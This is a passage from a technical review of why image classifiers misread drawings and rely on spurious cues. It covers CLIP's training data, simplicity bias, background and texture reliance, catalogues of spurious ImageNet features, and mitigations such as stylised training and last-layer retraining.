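That training limits the comparison in a more important way, because people received no practice while every model got a classifier fitted to thousands of labelled sketches from only 128 categories. The study therefore shows how much information about a sketch the networks' internal vectors contain, not what a classifier trained on photographs would have answered. The sketches also don't resemble shaded pencil drawings, because about 90% of the participants drew with a mouse or trackpad, in half a minute at most. The images have lost almost all familiar texture and gained very little hatching, so they mainly test the effect of losing texture.

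*SEVA* also includes a reverse test. CLIPasso, a drawing program, adjusts a small number of strokes until CLIP's internal vectors for the drawing are close to its vectors for a photograph. People found the results about as recognisable as human sketches with a similar amount of detail. Since matching CLIP's vectors produces drawings that people can recognise, those vectors must contain much of the shape information that people use. With very few strokes, the program's drawings and human sketches differed more in the meanings they suggested.

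A vision transformer's class token holds information about an image's style as well as its object. *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style*, a set of undated poster notes from the University of Toronto, tests this with images of the same objects in 1,000 artistic styles. A simple search for the nearest class token almost never found another image in the same style. With a linear map trained to pick out style, the search succeeded about 88% of the time. Another linear map extracts the object from the same token, but some of its mistakes look like interference from style. In one, the nearest neighbour of a broccoli was a lobster in the same style. Of the 16 wrong-object matches in the published gallery, eight share the style. The gallery is curated, so this proportion is not an error rate, but with so many styles a match would rarely happen by chance.

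The same notes suggest that training matters more than design. For scenes that an image generator had turned into line drawings, a vision transformer trained by the DINOv3 method found an image of the right category 97.9% of the time. MAE, a vision transformer with the same design, did so 25.5% of the time. The two differ in both training images and training method, so the comparison doesn't show which made the difference.

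### Did CLIP learn to read drawings by seeing drawings?

CLIP-type models do much better on drawings than networks trained on ImageNet. One explanation is that learning from text gives them a more abstract grasp of objects. A simpler one is that their training data came from the web and included many drawings.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already found a hint of this without any text model. A large convolutional network classified 42.5% of ImageNet-R correctly, and 75.8% after pretraining on about a billion Instagram images. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on a bigger version of ImageNet, with ten times as many labelled images, raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. Instagram contains plenty of artistic renditions, while ImageNet's collectors tried to exclude them. But the Instagram set was also about a hundred times larger than the bigger ImageNet, so this comparison alone can't show whether the renditions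 or the amount of data made the difference.

The evidence against the plain explanation comes from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023). LAION-400M, an openly available collection of images and texts from the web, contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contains near duplicates of 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had a near duplicate in that collection, but only 35% of those with no similar counterpart. This is a correlation, and popular sketches may also be easier to classify.

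So they removed the suspicious images and trained CLIP again. With s as the cosine similarity between two images' CLIP vectors, they deleted a LAION image x if, for any test image t,

$$s(t, x) > \max_{z \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z)$$

After this step, no remaining LAION image was closer to a test sketch than the closest ImageNet training image was. CLIP's accuracy fell only marginally, whereas it should have dropped towards that of ImageNet models if its advantage came from near copies of the test sketches.

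A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that at least 6.4% of the images in one of the pruned collections from that test, about 12 million, were still renditions. Deleting images that resemble a particular sketch of a violin doesn't remove sketches of other things, or of violins drawn differently.

This time they removed renditions as a category. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, counting an image as natural if it kept fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest, using strict thresholds to discard doubtful cases. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on collections of equal size and tested them on photographs and on seven sets of renditions, including ImageNet-Sketch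 and ImageNet-R. They also cleaned the test sets, because some of the supposed renditions were photographs.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

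When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them but none on photographs. The middle rows control for the strict filter's removal of collages and other ambiguous pictures, which might also have hurt the model. Putting back only clear renditions was enough to restore the accuracy. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, which makes it less likely that simply adding more photographs would close the gap.

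A model that has seen hardly any drawings evidently doesn't learn to interpret them from captions. Still, 17.8% is far above guessing, so some of what models learn from photographs transfers. Models that started with more photographs also needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy. Photographs may account for somewhat less than the full 17.8%, since in a test sample about 5% of the images the filter accepted as natural were something else.

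The two experiments are compatible. CLIP needs to have seen drawings, but not a near copy of the one it is classifying. Neither experiment shows whether it needs drawings of the same object. It may learn what a drawn violin looks like from drawn violins, or it may learn from drawings of all kinds that strokes are weak evidence of what an image shows. In a collection without drawings, fine parallel lines mostly appear on hair, fur or strings, so a network can usefully treat them as evidence of those things. Once the same lines appear with captions about dogs, ships and violins, they no longer predict any one object. Training CLIP on a collection that includes every kind of drawing except drawings of violins, then testing it on drawn violins, would distinguish the two explanations.

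### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models that answer in sentences can also name simple drawings. Freitas, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Drawing Identification Complexity Is Invariant to Modality in Vision-Language Models*, measured how simple a drawing can become before such a model stops recognising it. They took about 50 drawings each of 20 objects from Quick, Draw!, a collection of doodles that people made within 20 seconds, and reduced the strokes step by step to fewer straight segments. A drawing of a car, for instance, went from 48 segments to 17, then 12, then 7. For each object c they looked for the smallest drawing S that the model still named reliably:

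$$\mathrm{TS}(c) = \min_{S} |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[L_n(S) = c\big] \geq \rho N$$

Here |S| is the number of segments, L_n(S) is the model's answer on trial n of N, and ρ is the share of trials that must be correct. The models answered freely rather than choosing from a list.

Each model received the drawings both as images and as text listing the coordinates of the lines. The models generally needed fewer segments and made fewer errors with images, but the order of difficulty among objects was usually similar in both forms, even after correcting for how common each object's name is in books. Texture can't explain why some objects are harder than others in the text form, because a list of coordinates has no visible strokes or paper. The similar order suggests that part of the difficulty of drawings lies in the shapes themselves.

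The six models in this test, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024 or earlier, and newer systems have replaced them. The test was also easy in one respect, because it used only doodles that the Quick, Draw! game's own network had recognised. A doodle of seven straight segments has no hatching, so even a perfect score on such drawings would not show whether the shading in a pencil drawing can mislead a model.

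## Where do spurious features come from, and how common are they?

A network learns spurious features because they help it predict the labels of its training photographs. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve those predictions, and it does not distinguish cues that belong to an object from those that only accompany it.

### Two cues for one animal

Suppose a classifier is trained to tell oxen from camels, using equal numbers of photographs of each. The core cue, the shape of the head, indicates the right animal in only 90% of the photographs, because some of the animals face away from the camera. The spurious cue, the ground, indicates the right animal in 95%, because nearly all the oxen stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand. Within each class, the two cues' errors are independent.

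The most accurate way to combine such cues is to add up their log-odds. A cue that is right with probability p gets the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is 2.20 for the head and 2.94 for the ground. Each weight counts towards the animal that the cue points to, so the ground wins whenever the two disagree.

| Head | Ground | Share of training photographs | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.5% | Right |
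| Wrong | Right | 9.5% | Right |
| Right | Wrong | 4.5% | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5% | Wrong |

By following the ground, the classifier labels 95% of the training photographs correctly. If it followed the head instead, it would get 4.5% of the photographs right that it now gets wrong, but it would get another 9.5% wrong that it now gets right. If it were used in a region where oxen and camels stand on grass and sand equally often, the head would still indicate the right animal 90% of the time, but the classifier would keep following the ground and its accuracy would drop to 50%.

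The head still affects how confident the classifier is. The classifier gives its answer a probability of 99.4% when the cues agree, but only 68% when they disagree. So for an ox on sand, the classifier gives the correct evidence of an ox its full weight of 2.20 and still answers "camel".

If the network also learns a second core cue, such as the outline of the body, that is right 90% of the time independently of the others, the two core cues together weigh 4.39 and can outweigh the ground. Accuracy is then 98.1% in training and 90% once the ground stops being informative. The loss of accuracy therefore depends partly on how many core cues the network has learned to use.

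### Does training favour simple cues?

The ox classifier follows the ground because the ground predicts the label better, but networks can also follow a cue that predicts it worse. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple solutions. They call a feature simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate two classes as well as the feature allows. A linear feature, with one class on each side of a gap, needs one piece, while their 5-slab feature, in which the classes alternate in five bands along a line, needs four.

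Researchers trained networks on artificial data with several such features. To find out which ones a network used, they scrambled a feature by replacing its value in each example with the value from another example chosen at random, which breaks the feature's link with the label. In one test, a single simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all 249 complex features had no effect on how well the network separated the classes, while scrambling the simple one reduced its performance to chance. Networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the simple one.

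A version with images gave the same result. One half of each image showed a handwritten digit and the other a photograph of a vehicle. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four convolutional networks learned to classify the images by the digit alone, even though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

In the most surprising test, the simple feature now predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of the complex ones still predicted it perfectly. The networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new examples, although by the arithmetic of the ox example they should have used the complex ones.

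Shah and colleagues also analysed a small network with one hidden layer, trained on a linear feature, a 3-slab feature and noise. They proved that after training, the weights on the linear feature exceed those on the 3-slab feature by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs.

It is less certain that real images work this way. Shah and colleagues designed the data themselves, and they call the wider claim a conjecture. That claim also assumes that spurious features are simple, which they state as a hypothesis. Their measure gives no way to check this, because nobody knows how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate horns from humps in a photograph. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier work had to rely on partly artificial datasets because there was no general and rigorous definition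 of features. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than a vision transformer.

The extreme form of the bias also fits badly with measurements of ordinary classifiers. If ResNet-50 ignored shape as completely as those networks ignored the vehicles, breaking up the shapes of parts wouldn't have reduced its accuracy by almost three-quarters. A weaker version remains plausible, in which networks learn simple cues sooner and give them more weight. Shah and colleagues cite one finding in this direction, by Hermann and Lampinen (2020), that training increases a network's reliance on useful features already partly decodable before training.

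### How much does the background matter?

Backgrounds are the most studied spurious features, partly because researchers can cut an object out and paste it onto a different background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal* with ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and instrument. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified normal photographs with 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

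This shows that backgrounds are informative, but not that a network would rely on them when the object is also visible. To test that, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a background from another photograph of the same class or from a photograph of a random class. Both versions have the same rough edges from the cutting, so the difference in results comes from the background. The table gives their results for two ResNet-50s.

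| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background of its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

For the first network, the wrong background lowers accuracy by 6.0 percentage points. Accuracy is about 20 points lower on random backgrounds than on unaltered photographs, but most of that difference comes from the cutting and pasting. The drop caused by the wrong background ranged from 6 to 14 points across the ImageNet-trained networks and from 13 to 22 across those trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues couldn't explain why training on ImageNet made networks less dependent on the background. Finer classes reduced the drop by only 2.3 points, and more training images hardly reduced it.

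Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network give the background's class instead of the object's. That is a worst case over many backgrounds, and even the most misleading insect background made the network answer "insect" for only 52% of the objects that weren't insects. They also found that about 35% of images need their background for a correct answer, by counting images that a network classified correctly when unaltered but wrongly once the object was on a random background. Some of these errors must come from cutting out and pasting the object, since pasting lowers accuracy even when the new background fits.

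More accurate networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they lost less accuracy when the background was wrong. They had probably learned more core cues, so they could use a background cue, such as the ground in the ox example, without depending on it.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, extended this kind of test from nine classes to most of ImageNet and varied how badly the background fits. They removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled in the holes, and inserted objects from 918 classes. To measure the mismatch between two classes i and j, they compared the class vectors u in the last layer of ten classifiers:

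$$D_{ij} = 1 - \cos(u_i, u_j)$$

Accuracy fell as the distance between the object's class and the background's original class grew. This distance was averaged from ten sets of distances after putting them on a common scale. All 35 models tested, including CLIP, showed the pattern, and accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower for the most distant pairs than for the closest.

Distances based on WordNet or on CLIP's text vectors gave curves with a different shape. A likely reason is that a background supports its usual class, and some of that support also goes to classes with similar vectors. If so, the decline reflects which classes a classifier represents similarly more than which things belong together in the world. Natural scenes caused most of the interference. For a smaller group of backgrounds, more often scenes from human surroundings, accuracy rose with distance.

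Six representative models still predicted the correct class for an average of 13.3% of images after the object was removed and only the background remained, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong predictions were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one.

Bersch and colleagues also applied the logit lens to one vision transformer, using 75,000 of their composite images. In some misclassified images, which they call "found-but-lost", the lens ranked the object's class first at many patch tokens, although the model predicted another class. These cases resemble the violin example, but they became only modestly more frequent when the background was less suitable. Most of the drop in accuracy came from images in which few patch tokens showed any sign of the object, so an unsuitable background often seems to prevent the model from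 detecting the object at all.

When a model misclassifies an image despite having patches that favour the correct object, it may not have been able to use that evidence. In correctly classified images, patches favouring the object became dominant only in the last block, too late to influence the class token. The same may be true of the misclassified images.

### Searching ImageNet for graffiti and bird feeders

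Background experiments test for spurious features that researchers already suspect, so finding unexpected ones requires a search through the classes. In 2023, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, using a method based on principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.

They begin with the final image vector of a ResNet-50 and multiply each of its 2,048 numbers by the corresponding weight for a class k. The sum of the products, plus a constant, is the logit. They then apply the analysis to these products for all training photographs of the class. This splits the logit into one contribution per component:

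$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

Here α_l is the contribution of component l to the score of image x. For "hummingbird", the first components distinguish groups of training photographs, and one of these components responds to bird feeders.

To see what a component represents, the researchers started with a plain grey image and altered it slightly to make α_l as large as possible. With an ordinary network this would produce meaningless noise, so they used one trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, which produces recognisable images. For the feeder component, the result looked like a feeder without a bird.

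A person then judged ten components per class, using the generated image, the five training photographs where the component was strongest, and heat maps of the image areas responsible for it. Each class took about 45 seconds, and all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. After a second person removed doubtful cases, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained.

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for harmful features, meaning those that alone make a classifier predict a class when the object is absent. To confirm that a feature was harmful, they searched nine million photographs from Open Images for ones that showed the feature without the object. Four different networks classified graffiti-covered walls, with no train in sight, as "freight car". The researchers found 179 such photographs. Eucalyptus leaves were classified as "koala" and feeders as "hummingbird", in some cases even when bees were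 sitting on the feeders and "bee" was one of the possible answers.

A feeder is clearly visible in only 15% of the hummingbird photographs in the training set, and part of one in another 15%. It can still be strong evidence, because what matters is how rarely it appears with other classes. Suppose feeders appear in 15% of hummingbird photographs and in 0.01% of the rest (an invented figure), and all 1,000 classes are equally common. The odds of "hummingbird" given a feeder are then

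$$\frac{0.15}{999 \times 0.0001} \approx 1.5$$

or a probability of 60%, without any evidence of a bird. The absence of a feeder barely counts against a hummingbird, so ordinary test photographs would give little sign that anything is wrong.

Test accuracy does suffer when two classes share the feature. Jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and the networks misclassified many fountains as fireboats. In both situations, the error comes from how the photographs are distributed across the classes. Four networks with different designs made the same mistakes, which supports Neuhaus and colleagues' view that the training set is the main cause.

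These features are also evidence against the strict version of simplicity bias, in which a network learns only the simplest cue for each class. Graffiti and bird feeders are not obviously simpler than freight cars and hummingbirds, so such a network probably would not have learned them.

To compare more models, the researchers assembled Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 features. They scored each model on how well it separates these photographs from real images of the class, where 1 is perfect. Among models trained on the standard 1,000 classes, a vision transformer scored 0.850 and ConvNeXt, a large convolutional network, scored 0.803. Versions first trained on a larger ImageNet with about 21,000 classes scored 0.917 and 0.910. The larger set has separate classes for some of the features, such as bird feeders and eucalyptus. Some errors persisted, including an American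 flag classified as "flagpole".

These scores don't measure error rates on ordinary photographs. The researchers started with the images where the spurious component was strongest and selected ones that at least two of four networks had already misclassified. The collection shows that a particular mistake is possible and which models make it more often, but not how often it would occur among all photographs of graffiti, for example.

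The number of spurious features also depends on the criterion. Neuhaus and colleagues report that Salient ImageNet, the earlier catalogue, lists 630 in 357 classes. It covers the five most important single neurons for each class, and a feature counted as spurious if most of five annotators thought the highlighted area lay off the object. A feature can meet this criterion without being enough on its own to make a model predict the class. In Salient ImageNet's tests, adding noise to the spurious areas didn't affect classification significantly more or less than adding it to the core areas, so it is unclear how many of the 630 features do harm.

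Salient ImageNet, the larger catalogue, is also incomplete. It includes the fireboats' water jets but not the graffiti, the eucalyptus or the feeders. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest this is partly because it uses the top five neurons of each class, which often respond to very similar photographs. Their own method uses principal components, which are forced to differ. They found harmful features in 23% of ImageNet's classes, and Salient ImageNet lists spurious ones in about 36%, but other methods would probably find more.

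### Which parts of an image does a transformer depend on?

A catalogue describes classes, while someone investigating a single error needs to know what mattered in one image. Vision transformers allow a fairly clean test of this, because they can process an image with some patches missing. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding*, remove the 196 patch tokens one at a time and record the influence of each:

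$$z_k = \left|\hat{y} - \hat{y}^{(-k)}\right|$$

where ŷ is the model's confidence in the correct class and ŷ^(−k) its confidence without token k. A convolutional network would need something in place of the missing patch, such as a black square, and the square could affect the answer itself.

They then compare tokens outside the box that annotators drew around the object with tokens inside it. The Average Token Spuriosity Index (A-TSI) divides the mean influence outside by the mean influence inside. The Maximum Token Spuriosity Index (M-TSI) does the same with the single most influential token on each side:

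$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{k \in \text{out}} z_k}{\operatorname{mean}_{k \in \text{in}} z_k}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k \in \text{out}} z_k}{\max_{k \in \text{in}} z_k}$$

An M-TSI above 1 means that the background had more influence than the object. For example, if the most influential background token changes the confidence by 0.06 and the most influential object token changes it by 0.04, the M-TSI is 1.5.

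Kang and colleagues applied this to ImageNet's validation images, leaving out 11,221 in which the box covered almost the whole image. They compared three vision transformers of the same design. One learned from labels. DINO and MAE learned without them, DINO by matching the outputs of a second network and MAE by reconstructing hidden parts of images. On the 26,317 images that all three classified correctly, the average A-TSI was 0.54 for the supervised model, 0.33 for DINO and 0.61 for MAE. Learning without labels therefore doesn't by itself reduce reliance on the surroundings, since DINO had the lowest value and MAE the highest. The table shows the average M-TSI, with the size of the object measured in patches.

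| Images | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| At least one model wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| All correct, object up to 40 patches | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| At least one wrong, object up to 40 patches | 1.63 | 1.47 | 1.38 |
| All correct, object 121 to 160 patches | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| At least one wrong, object 121 to 160 patches | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

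Kang and colleagues conclude that misclassified images generally involve more spurious features, but their figures clearly support this only for small objects. For the largest objects, the supervised model and MAE had lower spurious-feature values on the images that at least one model misclassified.

Among correctly classified images, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the highest average index values for all three models, between 2.56 and 4.99. A ping-pong ball may fit inside a single patch, and the players around it are easier to see. A space bar is part of a keyboard, and ImageNet has other classes for keyboards, so nearly identical photographs have different labels. Some high values came from boxes that missed part of the object, and others from watermarks printed across the photograph.

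The method found a real spurious cue in the watermarks, but it detects compact cues like these better than diffuse ones. If grass fills 100 patches, removing one of them changes little, as with the strokes around the violin, so the index can be low even if the grass as a whole determines the answer. The index also compares locations in the image, not kinds of feature, so a model that recognised a violin only by its varnish would get a low value. Because z_k is an absolute difference, a token that lowers confidence in the correct class counts the same as one that raises it.

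### Confidence without most of the pixels

A more radical test removes almost the whole image. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, look for a sufficient input subset, a small set of pixels S that keeps the model's confidence in its answer c above a threshold:

$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

Here x_S is the image with every pixel outside S set to the average value over all images. For ImageNet, the threshold τ was 90%.

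The search masks pixels one group after another, starting with those that seem to matter least for the confidence, until every pixel is masked. It then restores them in reverse order and stops as soon as the confidence reaches 90%. Testing every pixel separately would take about four billion runs of the network for one ImageNet image, so Carter and colleagues estimate the effects from the gradient, the slope of the confidence with respect to each pixel, and mask 100 pixels at a time.

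On average, Inception v3, a convolutional network, needed only 9.14% of the pixels to classify an image. The figure ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40.0% for "English foxhound". These pixels often lay away from the object. For a pizza they followed the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they lay in the sky. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that pixels in which people see nothing meaningful are used as strong evidence for a class.

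A sufficient subset doesn't fully explain the decision, because the same panda photograph may contain another one on the panda's face. Where the pixels fall also depends on the search method. In ImageNet they gathered near the borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies on backgrounds. But when they ran the same fast search on the small images of CIFAR-10, the pixels again gathered near the edges, while the slower search gave different patterns, so the fast search may favour edges. The subsets from both searches are still sufficient, as the network's confidence on each one confirms.

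Networks are often overconfident on strange input, but Carter and colleagues argue that the signal here is a real property of the dataset. They kept only the selected pixels in all training and test images (10% for ImageNet and 5% for CIFAR-10), trained new networks on what was left, and compared the results with those from randomly chosen pixels.

| Pixels kept in training and testing | ImageNet, Inception v3 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 |
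|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.2% | 76.1% | 95.2% |
| Selected by the search | 71.4% | 65.7% | 95.0% |
| Chosen at random | 64.5% | 55.7% | 51.3% |

The new networks lost little accuracy, but this does not settle whether the signal is real. The search has access to the first network's answer for every image, including the test images, so the choice of pixels could reveal that answer. A second network might learn that pixels in a certain arrangement mean "ship", whatever their colours.

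Something like this seems to have happened with CIFAR-10. A ResNet20, which is smaller than a ResNet18, reached 92.5% accuracy on full images, but 94.9% when Carter and colleagues trained and tested it on only the 5% of pixels that a ResNet18 had selected. A ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% on full images to 92.5% on pixels selected by a ResNet20. In both cases the accuracy roughly matched that of the network that had selected the pixels, as expected if the new network was largely recovering the first network's predictions from the selection.

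The comparison with people has a similar weakness, because the pixels were selected for one particular network. Four participants identified only 19.2% of CIFAR-10 images from the selected 5% of pixels, where guessing would give 10%. But a second ResNet18, trained on full images in the same way, did only slightly better, classifying 25.8% of images correctly from the pixels selected for the first.

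Random pixels avoid this problem because their positions carry no information about the class. Networks trained on a random tenth of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph classified 55.7% to 64.5% of new ones correctly, so a sparse set of pixels does contain a real signal. Some of that signal surely comes from the object, since a random tenth of the pixels in a panda still forms a coarse picture of it. These results support Carter and colleagues' claim that a few pixels can be enough, but they are not evidence that the signal in those pixels is spurious.

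The fault can also lie in the combination of model and data, although the dispute assumes it must lie in one or the other. In the ox example, the ground was a real signal in the training photographs, and the classifier weighted it correctly for them. Relying on it caused errors only when the animals stood somewhere else. Likewise, if most of ImageNet's traffic lights appear against the sky, then sky is good evidence for a traffic light, but a network that relies on the sky will fail to recognise one in a tunnel.

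## What reduces these errors, and at what cost?

A network that relies on the sky to recognise traffic lights may improve if its training photographs also show traffic lights in tunnels. Other methods keep the original network and either give the misleading cue less weight in the last layer or remove it from the internal vectors while the network processes an image. Most of these methods reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary photographs, where the cue is usually associated with the correct label.

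### Repainting the training images

Geirhos and colleagues tried to reduce the reliance on texture by changing the training data. They gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. One lemur might have thick oil strokes and another flat patches of colour, so texture no longer predicts the class, but the outline mostly survives. The conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, were made with a different style-transfer method, so a network trained on the repainted photographs couldn't do well on the conflict images just by getting used to the quirks of one method.

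Training a ResNet-50 only on repainted photographs raised its shape bias to 81%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after normal training. Geirhos and colleagues avoided this loss by training on both kinds of image and then briefly on ordinary photographs again. The resulting network scored 76.7%. Using it as the starting point for object detection, in which a network draws boxes around objects, also raised the detection score from 70.7 to 75.1.

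They attributed such benefits to the networks relying more on shape. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) measured the shape bias of all these networks and found a problem with that explanation. Their results include accuracy on ImageNet-R, the collection of renditions, and ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage.

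| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Repainted photographs | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| Both, then ordinary photographs again | 20.5% | 76.8% | 25.6% | 42.3% |

The network in the last row does better than the ordinary one on all three test sets, yet its shape bias is slightly lower. The network with by far the highest shape bias does worst on damaged photographs. The gain on renditions is at most four percentage points, whereas adding real renditions to CLIP's training images more than doubled its accuracy on them. The models and datasets differ, but training on drawings looks like the better way to improve a model's classification of drawings.

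### Is shape bias what helps?

Repainting images makes texture unreliable, but it also shows the network a much wider variety of images. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tried to separate these effects. They trained small ResNets on 20 ImageNet classes, first on one kind of altered image and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. Some networks started with edge maps, which remove texture without adding variety of style. Others started with edge maps in the styles of paintings, or with blends of these stylised edge maps and the original photographs.

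The table shows how the networks classified 100 images with conflicting shape and texture, and their average accuracy on images with 15 kinds of damage. The shape bias is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
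| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps made the network choose by shape four times as often, but also made it slightly worse at recognising corrupted images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles in the training images makes a network robust, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

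Their comparison between edge maps and repainted photographs depends on how one measures shape bias. They count how often a network classifies images by shape, which favours edge maps by 46 to 34. The usual formula favours repainted photographs by 94% to 75%, because the network trained on them hardly ever classified images by texture. The blended images support their conclusion better, since training on them gave the highest accuracy on damaged photographs but the second-lowest shape bias by the formula. Relying less on texture could still help even if relying more on shape doesn't. The four networks that classified by texture least often were also the most robust, but all four were trained on varied styles, so the experiment can't show whether the robustness came from that training variety or from relying less on texture.

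Mummadi and colleagues also changed the style inside the network, without repainting anything. Each filter in a convolutional network produces a map of values X across the image, and the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that map carry much of the image's style. During training they replaced both with random numbers:

$$\hat{X} = \hat{\sigma}\,\frac{X - \mu}{\sigma} + \hat{\mu}$$

where σ̂ lies between 0.1 and 1 and μ̂ between −1 and 1. The pattern of high and low values across the image stays the same, but its overall strength and level no longer say anything about the class. With ordinary training photographs, this raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 86 out of 400 conflict images.

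A broader comparison also provides evidence against shape bias as a general cure. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Earlier studies had often mixed networks of different designs, so the design could have caused both the shape bias and the robustness. Among the 48, networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no clear exceptions. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered but misleading pictures, only networks with a strong texture bias improved much.

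The ImageNet-A result fits poorly with Hoak and colleagues' view that mismatched texture explains the errors on those pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that some texture bias may even be necessary to avoid them. However, the texture-biased networks they name were trained with modern recipes that improve accuracy in many ways at once, so the recipes could have caused both the texture bias and the better results. More texture bias also did not guarantee higher accuracy, since the most texture-biased network, with a shape bias of 13%, was 10.4% less accurate on ImageNet-A than the best one, whose shape bias was 17%.

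Average accuracy on damaged photographs is a poor test of whether a higher shape bias would help a network classify pencil drawings. Noise and blur mostly damage the original texture, whereas pencil strokes replace it with another that may lead the network to the wrong class. A network that follows shape when shape and texture conflict should therefore have an advantage on drawings.

### Reweighting what the network already computes

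Repainting the training images may not be necessary if an ordinary network already extracts the information it needs. Mummadi and colleagues found signs of this when they took a network trained on ordinary photographs, froze its filters, and used repainted photographs to tune only the numbers that rescale and shift the filters' outputs. The network then gave the shape answer on 130 of the 400 conflict images, up from 63. Since the filters hadn't changed, they must already have been extracting useful information about shape.

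Kirichenko and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about spurious features from an even simpler intervention. Their main test was Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, which the model must classify as waterbirds or landbirds. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, the bird appears on its usual kind of background, so the background is a strong spurious cue.

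Average accuracy hides the problem, because a classifier that looks only at the background gets 95% of such images right. Researchers therefore divide the images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and report the lowest accuracy among them:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\; P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{group } g)$$

where y is the correct class and ŷ the classifier's answer. The classifier that looks only at the background has a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

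Kirichenko and colleagues first train a network on all the images as usual. They then replace its last layer with a new one, trained on a small set of images in which all groups are equally common, while the rest of the network stays frozen. The method also favours solutions that use few features, because the network produces many more features than there are images in the small set. Retraining takes minutes even for ImageNet-sized data, because it only fits a linear classifier.

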